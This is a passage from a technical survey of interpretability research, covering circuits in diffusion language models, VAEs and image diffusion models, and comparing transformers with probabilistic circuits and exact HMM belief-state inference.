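Dream, one of the diffusion language models used to test CoDD, was made by further training the autoregressive model Qwen2.5-7B. DiffuLLaMA was made from LLaMA-2-7B in the same way. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared each diffusion model with the autoregressive model it came from to find out which circuits remain after the further training.

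Two of the four tasks, indirect object identification and greater-than, can be solved by reading from left to right. Countdown requires combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 6 and 8 with 6 × (8 − 4), so every choice has to fit the final result. Semantic infilling requires supplying a missing phrase that fits the text on both sides.

For each task and pair of models, Kong and colleagues took 500 examples that both models solved. They made a corrupted version of each by changing the visible text, for instance by raising the Countdown target by 1 and shuffling the numbers, and left the masks unchanged. They then scored the edges with EAP-IG, averaged the diffusion model's scores over its denoising steps, and kept the 1,000 edges with the largest absolute scores in each model.

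The table gives the overlap between the two sets of edges, calculated as in the bootstrap tests, and the average layer of the important components, weighted by their scores. If layer 4 had three quarters of the total score and layer 20 had the rest, this average would be 8.

| Task | Models | Edge overlap | Average layer, original | Average layer, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | Qwen, Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
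| Indirect objects | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen, Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen, Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | Qwen, Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Semantic infilling | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

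Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining preserves much of the old computation on left-to-right tasks but moves it to earlier layers on tasks that depend on the whole sequence. In the clearest contrast, Qwen and Dream share about 324 of their top 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task but only about 16 on Countdown.

The other two tasks fit this account less well. For Qwen and Dream, the overlap is higher on semantic infilling than on indirect objects, so only the change in depth suggests that the circuit was rebuilt. That change may be unreliable too. The average layer fell by 9.9 with the three denoising steps of the main experiment, but by only about 3 in a separate check with two or four steps, which is less than on the greater-than task. Edge overlap also depends on the corrupted prompt, since a harder version of the indirect object prompts raised it from 0.193 to 0.390.

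Ablations provide some support for the main contrast. On the indirect-object task, removing the edges that both models shared lowered accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of random edges outside that set left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, zeroing important components in layers 2 to 8 of a diffusion model lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while control ablations left it at 89.4%. The 91.2% starting accuracy is puzzling because it matches neither the models' accuracy on all Countdown problems (47.7% for Dream and 32.2% for DiffuLLaMA) nor the 100% expected of both on the selected set.

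The retrained models also seem to spread the computation over more components. When Kong and colleagues multiplied each component's output by the model's final matrix, a few components in Qwen and LLaMA strongly favoured names on the indirect object task, but no small group stood out as clearly in the diffusion models. If this holds more generally, circuits in diffusion language models will be harder to summarise as a short list of heads with distinct roles.

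The evidence comes from models with seven billion parameters, but the tasks are short and artificial. For Countdown, it covers only the problems that both models in a pair could solve, which are a fifth of the total. Kong and colleagues don't claim to have found complete circuits. The top 1,000 edges are the connections with the highest scores, and the ablations show that some of them are necessary for the task but don't show that together they are sufficient.

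### Intervening on a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has no denoising steps, but its output is still a whole picture or table row, and it draws its latent code at random. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, define a circuit as a set of latent dimensions together with the encoder pathways that carry information to them from a group of inputs. They looked for such circuits with four kinds of intervention:

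| Intervention | What they measured |
|---|---|
| Change one group of inputs, such as a person's financial data | How far the latent code moves |
| Vary one latent dimension | How much the decoder's output changes |
| Replace an encoder layer's output with its value on another input | How far the latent code moves |
| Change a group of inputs while holding one encoder layer fixed | How much of the effect on the latent code disappears |

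An earlier version of the second intervention varied every latent dimension from −3 to 3, which exaggerates the importance of dimensions that hardly vary in practice. Suppose a dimension has a standard deviation of 0.1 and each unit of change alters the output by 2. The output then changes by an average of 3.0 over the range from −3 to 3, even though nearly all of that range is outside what the decoder normally receives. Roy and colleagues instead vary each dimension by up to three of its own standard deviations, which gives an average change of 0.3 in this example.

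The experiments covered five types of VAE, each trained with three random seeds on each of four tabular datasets and on dSprites, a collection of simple artificial shapes. All 75 networks had ten latent dimensions and three hidden layers in the encoder. The next table compares a standard VAE with a β-VAE, which puts four times as much weight on the penalty that keeps the latent codes close to a fixed simple distribution. The effect is the average change in output from varying a latent dimension.

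| Dataset | Effect, standard VAE | Effect, β-VAE | Reconstruction error, standard VAE | Reconstruction error, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.477 | 0.951 |
| Credit default | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.246 | 0.523 |
| Bank marketing | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.297 | 0.791 |
| Wine quality | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.361 | 0.867 |
| dSprites | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.246 | 0.260 |

On the income data, changing the β-VAE's latent code had almost no effect on its output, so there was hardly any circuit to find. On dSprites, a β-VAE worked nearly as well as a standard VAE.

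### Why the image results don't carry over to tables

With the extra penalty, a latent dimension must reduce the reconstruction error by more to be worth using. Suppose a dimension adds 2 to the penalty and lowers the reconstruction error by 5. A standard VAE will use it, but a β-VAE with a fourfold penalty will leave it unused, because it now adds 8. Roy and colleagues argue that this affects tables more than images because columns are less redundant than neighbouring pixels. A dimension for a shape's position helps to reconstruct many pixels, while a dimension for a person's income may help with only a few columns.

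The number of outputs may also explain part of the difference. A dSprites image has 4,096 outputs, while the tables have between 11 and about 100. If the loss adds up the errors over all outputs, as is common, the same penalty is much weaker relative to the total error for the images. The experiment used only one penalty weight, so its results can't separate this effect from the effect of data type.

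VAEs trained on tables also have less clearly separated circuits, because the columns of a table are correlated. In dSprites, shape, size and position vary independently, so a VAE can represent each with its own latent dimensions. Age, education and occupation are related, so a dimension that helps to reconstruct one will usually carry information about the others. Roy and colleagues measured this separation with a modularity score that is 0 if every dimension responds equally to all input groups and 1 if each responds to only one. The average was 0.092 for tables and 0.125 for dSprites, which is about a quarter lower, although the paper's abstract reports a difference of roughly 50%. Modularity was low everywhere. Over all 75 networks, it was 0.099 for the meaningful groups and 0.080 even when inputs were assigned to groups at random.

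The last two interventions couldn't distinguish the encoder's layers on either kind of data. The encoder is a simple chain, so holding any one layer fixed blocks the entire effect of changing the input. Replacing a whole layer's output gives the later layers everything they would have received from the other input, so every layer looks about equally important. In a transformer, information can bypass a component through the residual stream, so the same tests are informative.

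The study therefore identifies which latent dimensions affect the output and which groups of inputs they respond to, but it doesn't trace a connected circuit through the encoder. All the networks were small, and the only image data were artificial shapes. The measured effect of a latent dimension also partly reflects how well the VAE reconstructs its inputs, since the correlation between this effect and reconstruction error was −0.886.

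### Finding responsible components in image models

Most work on image diffusion models has looked for the layers or features that produce a particular kind of content. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses activation patching to find the attention layers that determine the words on a sign. It saves the keys and values that attention layers compute from a prompt asking for one text, inserts them while the model draws a sign with another text, and selects the layers that best transfer the first text. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) looks for the blocks where a word in the prompt contributes most to the image through attention. It then gives only those blocks a neutral prompt and checks whether the corresponding style or object disappears.

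Finding a component by the size of its activations can be misleading. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) removes the contribution of block 18 in a text-to-image model at all 4,096 image positions, and concludes that this block adds the concept being studied, such as curly hair. A few dozen positions had unusually large activations, but their content was irrelevant to the concept.

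Sparse autoencoders can identify units smaller than a layer. *SAeUron* (2025) trains one on activations from every denoising step of Stable Diffusion, then selects the features most important for an unwanted concept and changes only those during generation. Like the layer studies, this can show that a part is responsible for some content without showing how it works with other parts.

Yamamoto and colleagues searched more broadly in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They scored 1,375 attention and MLP components for five properties, including door colour, wetness and whether the picture looked like an oil painting or a watercolour. They computed the scores at step 6 of 28, using a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients, and averaged them over 16 prompt pairs per property. To test the scores, they swapped the outputs of the top components between the paired runs at every step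 and checked whether the property changed. For comparison, they repeated the search using a vision-language model given Stable Diffusion's estimate of the final image at step 6. The table shows the percentage of successful swaps.

| Components swapped | Random choice | Scores from the estimated image | Scores from the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 56.2 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 38.8 | 65.0 |
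| 16 | 8.7 | 58.8 | 81.2 |
| 32 | 12.5 | 60.0 | 86.3 |

Changing 32 components, about 2% of those tested, was therefore usually enough to change the property. The MLP layer in the first block scored highly for all the properties examined, while most of the other top components differed from property to property. This is good evidence that specific components are responsible for these properties in a full-sized image model, but Yamamoto and colleagues didn't test the connections between them. They also tested only one model, and used another AI model to judge the pictures without a human check.

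### A two-head circuit for placing objects

The clearest connected circuit comes from much smaller models. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained image models from scratch on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". The data had three shapes, two colours and eight spatial relations. The largest model had 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

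In one version, every word had a fixed random vector, so its representation contained nothing about the rest of the prompt. This model placed the first object in two stages. A head in layer 2 compared the relation word with each image position and marked where the object should go. For "above", the marks were strongest at the top. A head in layer 4 used these marks to copy shape information, such as "square", to the marked positions.

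Stopping the layer-2 head from reading the relation words lowered spatial-relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. Stopping the layer-4 head from reading the object words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. To test the connection, Wang, Fan and Pan fed the first head's output directly into the second, along with the position information. The marked positions then attended to the word "square", but mostly didn't without the marks. These results are evidence for an edge between the two heads as well as for the importance of each, although the smaller drop in shape accuracy suggests the model has other ways to draw the right shape.

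The circuit changed when the model used T5, a pretrained text encoder that mixes information from the whole sentence into each word. The image model took the relation mainly from the second shape word, and hiding the relation words had little effect. To confirm this, the researchers subtracted the "lower left" direction from that word's vector and added a multiple of the "lower right" direction, and the objects moved accordingly.

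Both versions learned the task well, but adding "the" before the second object lowered the T5 version's accuracy on spatial relations from 81% to 50%. The version with random vectors stayed at about 85%. Two models can therefore use different circuits and do equally well on the training format, and the circuits help explain why one fails on new wording.

The evidence for larger models is weak. In the pretrained model PixArt-Sigma, the same methods found a few heads associated with spatial relations. However, the model placed objects with any success for only 8 of 30 object pairs, and it is hard to find a reliable circuit for a task that the model usually fails.

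### Attribution graphs for a large image model

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, looked for connected circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], a large image model that generates a picture in four steps. Its early blocks process text and image separately except in attention, where they exchange information. The researchers trained one transcoder for the text side and another for the image side of each of the first 16 blocks. The transcoders also take the current denoising step as input, because the same MLP layer's activations differ greatly between the start and end of generation.

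The method freezes attention and normalisation and adds error terms, as is done for language models. The graph explains one feature at one image position and one step, such as a feature for a cat's eyes, rather than the whole output. The method uses that feature's value before the threshold as the output measure. Edges can run in either direction between text features and image features.

A graph typically starts with about 10,000 nodes, because the same feature can be active at many positions. Combining these copies leaves 900 to 1,000 nodes, and pruning then removes more than half of these. Building one graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100 graphics processor.

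To test the graphs, Mazur and colleagues strengthened or suppressed features during generation and examined the resulting images. In ten of the experiments, human annotators compared the images without knowing which came from an intervention. In one test, the researchers tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. With the same number of features changed, features chosen from the graph worked more often than the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active at the same time. The result also held in FLUX.1[dev], and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed an effect in the same direction.

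This is the best evidence so far for connected circuits in a large image model, and the comparison with features that were merely active together suggests that the connections matter. But Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find their examples, so the published cases don't show how often the method succeeds. The graphs also cover only the first 16 of FLUX.1[schnell]'s 57 blocks. The intervention tests run through the whole model, but it is unknown what the remaining 41 blocks do with the traced features.

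## Comparing a transformer's computation with exact inference

Given the text so far, a PC and a transformer can each return a probability for every possible next token, so we can compare how well they predict and look for the reasons when one does worse. Exact inference also helps us study a transformer's internal computation. If the training data come from a known HMM, we can calculate what an ideal predictor would have to track, then check whether the transformer tracks it too.

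### Mixing probabilities or adding logits

PCs still predict text less well than transformers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, trace part of the gap to the last step of the calculation. Both models condense the text so far into a short vector and turn that vector into a distribution over the vocabulary. In a PC, the vector holds the probabilities of $k$ hidden states, and the prediction is an average of $k$ fixed distributions:

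$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{z=1}^{k} p(z \mid x_{<t})\, p(x_t \mid z).$$

A transformer multiplies its vector by a matrix to get logits and then applies the softmax function.

An average of the $k$ distributions can't give a token a higher probability than the highest it has in any of them. Each distribution adds up to 1, so the tokens' highest possible probabilities add up to at most $k$. With two hidden states and four tokens, they average at most 0.5 per token. A transformer with a vector of two numbers has no such limit. Suppose its matrix gives the four tokens the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The vector (5, 0) then produces logits of 5, 0, −5 and 0, so the first token has a probability of 0.987. A vector of the same length in another token's direction gives that token the same probability. This matters for language because the text so far often almost determines the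 next token.

To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues swapped the output steps of an HMM and a two-layer transformer. Their Logit-HMM takes the logarithms of the HMM's state probabilities and passes them through a matrix and a softmax. Their Prob-Transformer turns the transformer's final vector into weights for averaging fixed distributions. The table shows the four models and their parameter counts with vectors of 128 entries.

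| | Averages probabilities | Adds logits |
|---|---|---|
| HMM reads the text | HMM, 6.45 million | Logit-HMM, 12.93 million |
| Transformer reads the text | Prob-Transformer, 13.27 million | Transformer, 13.27 million |

The models were trained on about 20,000 sequences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and 200,000 from WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. On both datasets, each model that adds logits did better than its counterpart that averages probabilities. The Logit-HMM did about as well as the transformer on the Penn Treebank. On WikiText-103 it beat the Prob-Transformer but not the ordinary transformer, so the output step explains only part of the gap.

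The plain HMM has half as many parameters as the others, which may account for some of its deficit. The two transformers are the same size, so comparing them is fairer. The Logit-HMM also lacks the property that makes a PC useful. Its softmax is nonlinear, so in general we can't sum out an unknown token by pushing the sum down to the input nodes.

### Separation rank

The rest of the gap might come from how the models combine information from different parts of the text. Zhao and colleagues measure this with the separation rank. If we divide the variables into groups A and B, the separation rank of a function $f$ is the smallest number $R$ for which

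$$f(x_A, x_B) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} g_r(x_A)\, h_r(x_B).$$

If A and B are independent, their joint distribution needs only one term. Suppose instead that a sequence consists of two random bits followed by a copy of them. The first half has four possible values, and each needs its own term because it goes with a different second half, so the separation rank between the halves is 4. For 16 random bits and a copy, it is 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

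A PC whose vtree first separates the two halves needs one product node at the root for each of these terms. If the vtree instead pairs every bit with its copy, the PC is much smaller. Each pair needs only a sum over two products, one for 0 and one for 1, and product nodes can join the pairs because they are independent. Both circuits represent the same distribution, with the same separation rank between the halves.

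Zhao and colleagues' first theorem states that a PC that follows a vtree can reach a separation rank similar to a transformer's for some division of the variables that suits the vtree. The proof in the appendix is incomplete because it only gives an upper limit on the PC's rank and doesn't show that a PC can reach it. The conclusion is still plausible, because the copying example reaches a rank of the claimed order.

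### Fixed and flexible routes

A transformer doesn't need a vtree fixed in advance. Its attention weights depend on the input, so a head can attend to the neighbouring token in one text and a distant token in another. Zhao and colleagues tested this difference on two copying tasks. In one, a copy immediately follows each random token. In the other, the second half of the sequence repeats the first. The table gives the average negative log-probability of the correct token (lower is better).

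| Data | PC that pairs neighbours | PC that pairs distant copies | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent copies | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Distant copies | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

These numbers fit sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 512. Guessing at random would then score 6.24, and perfect copying would score 3.02 because about half of the tokens are unpredictable. On that reading, the transformer copies perfectly, while a PC with the wrong vtree learns nothing useful. (The paper describes scoring only the copied tokens in the distant task. Perfect copying would then score 0, so the reported averages seem to include the random tokens too.)

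To find out whether fixed routes also hurt a transformer, Zhao and colleagues restricted the attention of some transformers to a fixed tree. On a mixture of the two copying tasks, an ordinary transformer scored 3.077, and the restricted ones scored 3.312 and 3.154. On the Penn Treebank, the ordinary transformer scored 3.818, and the restricted ones scored 3.827 and 3.871. They conclude that a fixed structure hurts any type of model, but in this test it worsened the scores on real text only slightly.

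A PC can use several vtrees if a sum node at the root mixes circuits that follow different vtrees. The result is still decomposable, and Zhao and colleagues show that this class is more expressive than circuits with a single vtree. For example, two functions may each have a small circuit even though no single vtree gives small circuits for both. If a binary variable selects between the functions, a mixture of the two circuits represents the combined function compactly. No small circuit with a single vtree can represent it, because fixing the selector at each of its values would give small circuits for both functions with the same vtree.

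In practice, the gain from combining separately trained circuits was uneven. The score improved from 6.219 to 5.431 on the mixed copying tasks and from 6.975 to 6.779 on a small set of sentences about air travel, but stayed at 6.527 on the Penn Treebank. Nobody yet knows how to train such mixtures well enough for real text.

### Allowing some error doesn't remove the limits

*On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* (Leland and Choi, 2025) shows that finding a compact PC that closely approximates a given distribution is NP-hard in general. The paper measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The result applies to every model with tractable marginals, for any permitted error below 0.25.

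The proof uses a logical formula $F$ over the variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and one extra variable $Y$. Let $P$ be the uniform distribution over all assignments in which either $Y$ is true and $F$ holds, or $Y$ is false and every $X_i$ is true. If $F$ has no solution, $Y$ is never true. If $F$ has $m \geq 1$ solutions, $Y$ is true with probability $m/(m+1)$, which is at least 0.5. An approximation with an error below 0.25 therefore gives a probability below 0.25 that $Y$ is true in the first case and above 0.25 in the second. We could then determine whether $F$ has a solution from one approximate marginal query, but no fast method is known for that problem.

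Requiring determinism makes compact approximation even harder. Leland and Choi give the example of an $n \times n$ grid of bits, where a row or column counts if its sum is divisible by 3. A grid is allowed if an odd number of its rows or an odd number of its columns count. A decomposable PC can combine a small circuit for the rows with a small one for the columns. But many grids meet both conditions, so the two branches overlap. A deterministic PC needs a size exponential in $n$, even when allowed an error of almost 1/16.

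These results concern worst cases and don't show that natural language is one of them. Leland and Choi also point out that a small total variation distance doesn't guarantee accurate answers about rare events. With a distance of 0.01, a PC could give an event a probability of 0.01 when the true value is 0.001, a tenfold error. A close overall fit might therefore not be enough for an HMM that guides a language model towards a rare condition.

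### Looking for beliefs inside a transformer

To predict data from an HMM as well as possible, a model needs the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. This distribution, called the belief state, contains more information than the next-token probabilities. Suppose a process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit, and we don't know where in the pattern we started. After seeing "01", we know that a random bit comes next, followed by a 0. After "10", the next symbol is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but this is because we don't know whether the 0 we saw was the random bit or the start of the pattern. The two texts therefore give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the one after it.

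In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in small transformers trained to predict the next token. Their main example, Mess3, is an HMM with three hidden states, each of which prefers a different token. A belief state assigns a probability to each hidden state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Mess3's belief states form a fractal in this triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional final residual stream to the three probabilities, and its outputs reproduced the fractal, even on inputs that they hadn't used to fit the map. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs before fitting, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the shape wasn't a product of the fitting.

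In Mess3, we can calculate the belief state linearly from the next-token probabilities, so this result doesn't show that the transformer stores anything more. The results for a second process do show this. That process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. The distances between belief states in the transformer matched the true distances closely (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The belief states were readable only from all the layers together.

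Shai and colleagues stress that they found a representation but didn't test whether the transformer has a circuit that updates it. They also cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, though training tends to produce one.

### How attention approximates the update

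Exact inference in an HMM updates the belief about the hidden state one symbol at a time, and each update depends on the previous one. A single-layer transformer can't do this because it processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies what such a transformer does instead when trained on Mess3.

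They propose that attention treats each token as separate evidence. It starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states, $\Pr(S_d)$, and adds one correction for each token $z_s$:

$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big].$$

We can try this on the earlier HMM with two hidden states. If we know only that the current symbol is 1, the probability of state A rises from 0.5 to 0.727, a correction of 0.227. The correction from an earlier symbol is smaller, multiplied by 0.8 for each step back in time, because the state may have changed since then.

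| Symbols so far | Exact belief in A | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| 1, 0 | 0.380 | 0.404 |
| 1, 1 | 0.851 | 0.909 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.905 | 1.055 |

The sum is a reasonable approximation, but it counts repeated evidence too heavily and can exceed 1. The transformer's MLP layer corrects these errors. Piotrowski and colleagues found a fractal close to the one their formula predicts in the activations after attention, and the fractal of the exact belief states after the MLP layer.

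The formula also predicts what individual parts of the attention head should look like. If $x$ is the probability of switching from one hidden state of Mess3 to another given state, a token's influence should be multiplied by $1 - 3x$ at each step. With $x = 0.15$, the attention weights should be multiplied by 0.55 per step, regardless of which tokens occur. The trained weights followed this pattern. The vectors that the head copies from each position also formed three clusters, one for each token, pointing towards the corners of the triangle.

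The most telling prediction is for values of $x$ above 1/3, where the factor $1 - 3x$ is negative. A token should then raise the probability of a state after one step and lower it after the next. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce this pattern. As expected, transformers with one head predicted worse and represented the belief states incompletely. With two heads, one contributed the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

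This comes much closer to a demonstrated circuit than a linear map does, because it explains what the attention head reads, which positions it attends to and what it adds. But the formula fits less well when each token reveals a lot about the hidden state, and Piotrowski and colleagues can't yet describe exactly how the MLP layer turns the approximate beliefs into the exact ones. The analysis also covers only a one-layer network and a single family of HMMs.

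Deeper transformers could use other methods. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives a construction that estimates the update for each token from how often pairs and triples of tokens occur in the prompt. It then combines the updates for neighbouring tokens in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and so on, so a text of 20,000 tokens needs only about 15 rounds. The construction shows that a transformer could approximate the exact belief this way, but not whether trained models do.

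### Several processes at once

A text usually depends on several things that change separately, such as its topic and its grammar. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined five independent three-state processes into one stream, in which each token encoded all five outputs. A joint belief over the five processes has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Separate beliefs about each process have ten dimensions in total, two per process, and contain the same information if the processes are independent.

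The transformers learned separate beliefs. About ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations, compared with 135 for a joint belief. When the researchers made the processes slightly dependent, the transformers still learned separate beliefs first, even though this made their predictions worse. They added dimensions only gradually. A PC can also represent independent parts separately by using a product node, but its designer has to specify the node's scope or find it with a structure search.

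Separate beliefs can also be exact for processes that influence each other. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove that the exact belief about two agents that each react to the other's last action stays split into one belief per agent if it starts that way. They trained transformers on the behaviour of two such simulated agents and could read both beliefs from the trained transformer almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992).

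Ehrlich and colleagues then tested whether the transformer uses these beliefs. They replaced its belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence, and compared the next-token probabilities with those that exact inference gives for the altered belief. If the divergence from the exact answer is 0.50 when the edit has no effect and 0.01 for an unedited model on its own sequence, an edit that brings it down to 0.02 closes 0.48 / 0.49, or 98%, of the gap. They report closing about that much, which is good evidence that the later calculation depends on the represented belief, although they couldn't steer the model effectively on every process they tried.

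### Beliefs in existing language models

All these transformers were trained on data from the process in question. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models not trained for this purpose. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters from one of 40 HMMs, 30 of them newly designed. The models had to work out the HMM's rules from the prompt while tracking its hidden state.

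After 5,000 to 10,000 letters, the predictions stopped improving. Qwen3.5-9B's were typically about as accurate as those of an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues note that a simple rule about recent letters could reach this accuracy without any belief state. But a linear map could recover the belief states from the activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the HMM.

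A linear map can fit belief states with a high R² even if the model merely keeps the last few letters in its residual stream. The map can add up a separate correction for each symbol itself, and the table for the two-state HMM shows that this sum is already close to the exact belief. Balcells and colleagues therefore compared their maps with what simpler information could explain. They found that belief states were easier to read than next-token probabilities would account for in the HMMs where theory predicts a difference, but not in Mess3, where it predicts none.

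They also replaced the part of the activations that the linear map had identified. Inserting the right belief state kept the predictions about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated one made them much worse, so this part of the activations affects the output. The experiments don't identify the attention heads and MLP layers that compute this part, and some results were weaker or absent in the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B.

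### Data from a grammar

An HMM can't easily describe phrases nested inside other phrases. A probabilistic grammar can, using rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", each with a probability. To compute the probability that a symbol $X$ produces the words from position $i$ to position $j$, we add up all the rules and all the places where the phrase could divide:

$$I_X(i,j) = \sum_{X \to YZ}\; \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} P(X \to YZ)\; I_Y(i,k)\; I_Z(k+1,j).$$

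For a fixed text length, this is a smooth and decomposable PC. It doesn't follow a single vtree, because the same sum node combines products that split the phrase in different places. So grammars are a natural example of the wider class that Zhao and colleagues found hard to train.

An ideal predictor of such data has to track which phrases might still be open. Shai and colleagues (2024) note that an HMM can describe matched brackets with an infinite chain of hidden states, one for each depth. A transformer has a finite residual stream, so it could only represent the belief states of a large grammar in compressed form. The experiments above used small processes and don't show what this compressed form would look like. Even if we found the probabilities $I_X(i,j)$ in the activations, we would still have to show that the transformer combines the parts of a phrase as the formula does.

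### Compiling a network into a logical circuit

Researchers can also apply exact inference to a neural network directly, by converting the network into a tractable circuit with the same outputs. Arenas and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which Shi, Shih, Darwiche and Choi did this for binary neural networks. They also cite similar work on random forests and Bayesian classifiers. As with a Bayesian network, the conversion can be slow, but later queries are fast.

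Take a neuron that outputs 1 if at least two of its three binary inputs are 1. We can read the inputs in order and keep a running total. If the first two inputs are equal, they determine the output, and otherwise the third input does. The decision diagram has four nodes: one for the first input, two for the second and one for the third. Each node has the form "if this input is 1, continue here, otherwise continue there". Darwiche explains that a diagram of this kind is automatically deterministic and decomposable if it reads each input at most once.

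For a neuron with 256 inputs and weights of −1 or 1, the diagram needs at most one node per input for each possible running total, or 32,896 nodes in all, far fewer than the 2²⁵⁶ possible input combinations. But if a network has ten such neurons in its first layer, the diagram has to track ten running totals at once, which can have up to 257¹⁰ combinations, more than 10²⁴. Many of these may lead to the same output and can be merged, so the diagram can be far smaller, but this method doesn't guarantee that. This growth also explains why a limit on width matters so much for computing exact SHAP values in binarized networks. With arbitrary real weights, every combination of inputs could have a different total, so the diagram for even one neuron could be too large to compile.

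Sentential decision diagrams are more flexible because they follow a vtree instead of a fixed order of inputs, and Darwiche notes that they can be exponentially smaller. Language models, with their billions of real-valued weights, are still far beyond what these circuits can handle.

Compiling is useful because the answers cover every input. Arenas and colleagues show how to count the accepted inputs that agree with a given one in exactly $k$ features. Their example circuit classifies conference papers by four features. It accepts a paper that follows the guidelines, contains a deep theoretical result and has nice applications but offers no new framework. Of the four papers that differ from this one in a single feature, two are accepted and two are rejected. The same count for a compiled network would show exactly how fragile each of its decisions is.

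The compiled circuit gives the same output as the network on every input, but it calculates that output differently. The circuit is a decision diagram that reads the inputs one at a time and keeps running totals, while the network computes all the neurons of a layer in parallel.

### Does a distilled circuit explain the language model?

The HMMs that guide language models imitate them much less closely than a compiled circuit imitates its network. Someone could still argue that such an HMM explains the language model, because it was trained on the model's own texts, makes similar predictions, and lets us calculate the probability of each of its hidden states at any point. If it predicts what the model will write, its states might show what the model tracks.

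If a model predicts different continuations for two beginnings of a text, it must distinguish them somewhere in its computation. A close match with exact inference over whole continuations therefore shows which beginnings the model has to distinguish, but not how it represents or computes the difference. For example, three methods described earlier produce nearly the same belief from the same symbols: updating the belief one symbol at a time, correcting a sum of separate contributions, and combining the updates in pairs.

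The HMM's own states are also partly arbitrary. Shai and colleagues (2024) point out that infinitely many HMMs can generate the same process. They avoid this problem by using a minimal HMM for a known process, but nothing similarly singles out an HMM with 4,096 states fitted to samples of English. And where the HMM's predictions differ from the language model's, as with the coach and the employee, the HMM can't explain the language model at all.

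To support the claim, one would first have to find the HMM's belief states in the language model's activations. A linear map from the activations should predict these states on new texts better than the last few tokens or the next-token probabilities do. Yidou-Weng and colleagues' hybrid is a start, since it uses a linear layer to predict the HMM's hidden state from the transformer's last vector. But they trained that layer to improve the HMM's forecasts. Its success therefore shows that the vector contains useful information, but doesn't show that the transformer has states like the HMM's.

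Next, one would change the belief in the language model and check whether its predictions change the way the HMM's would, as Ehrlich and colleagues did for the simulated agents. It's important to check predictions beyond the next token. In an HMM, a changed belief carries forward to every later step. In Piotrowski and colleagues' one-layer transformer, it wouldn't, because the attention head at the next position computes a new belief from the original tokens. Editing the final belief at one position would therefore change only the prediction at that position. This test could distinguish two mechanisms that make identical predictions without an intervention.

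One would also have to identify the heads and MLP layers that carry out the update and test them like any other proposed circuit. Finally, one should repeat the procedure with a second HMM that fits the texts equally well but has different hidden states. If both HMMs pass every test, the evidence supports only what they have in common, because a behaviour can have more than one valid circuit.
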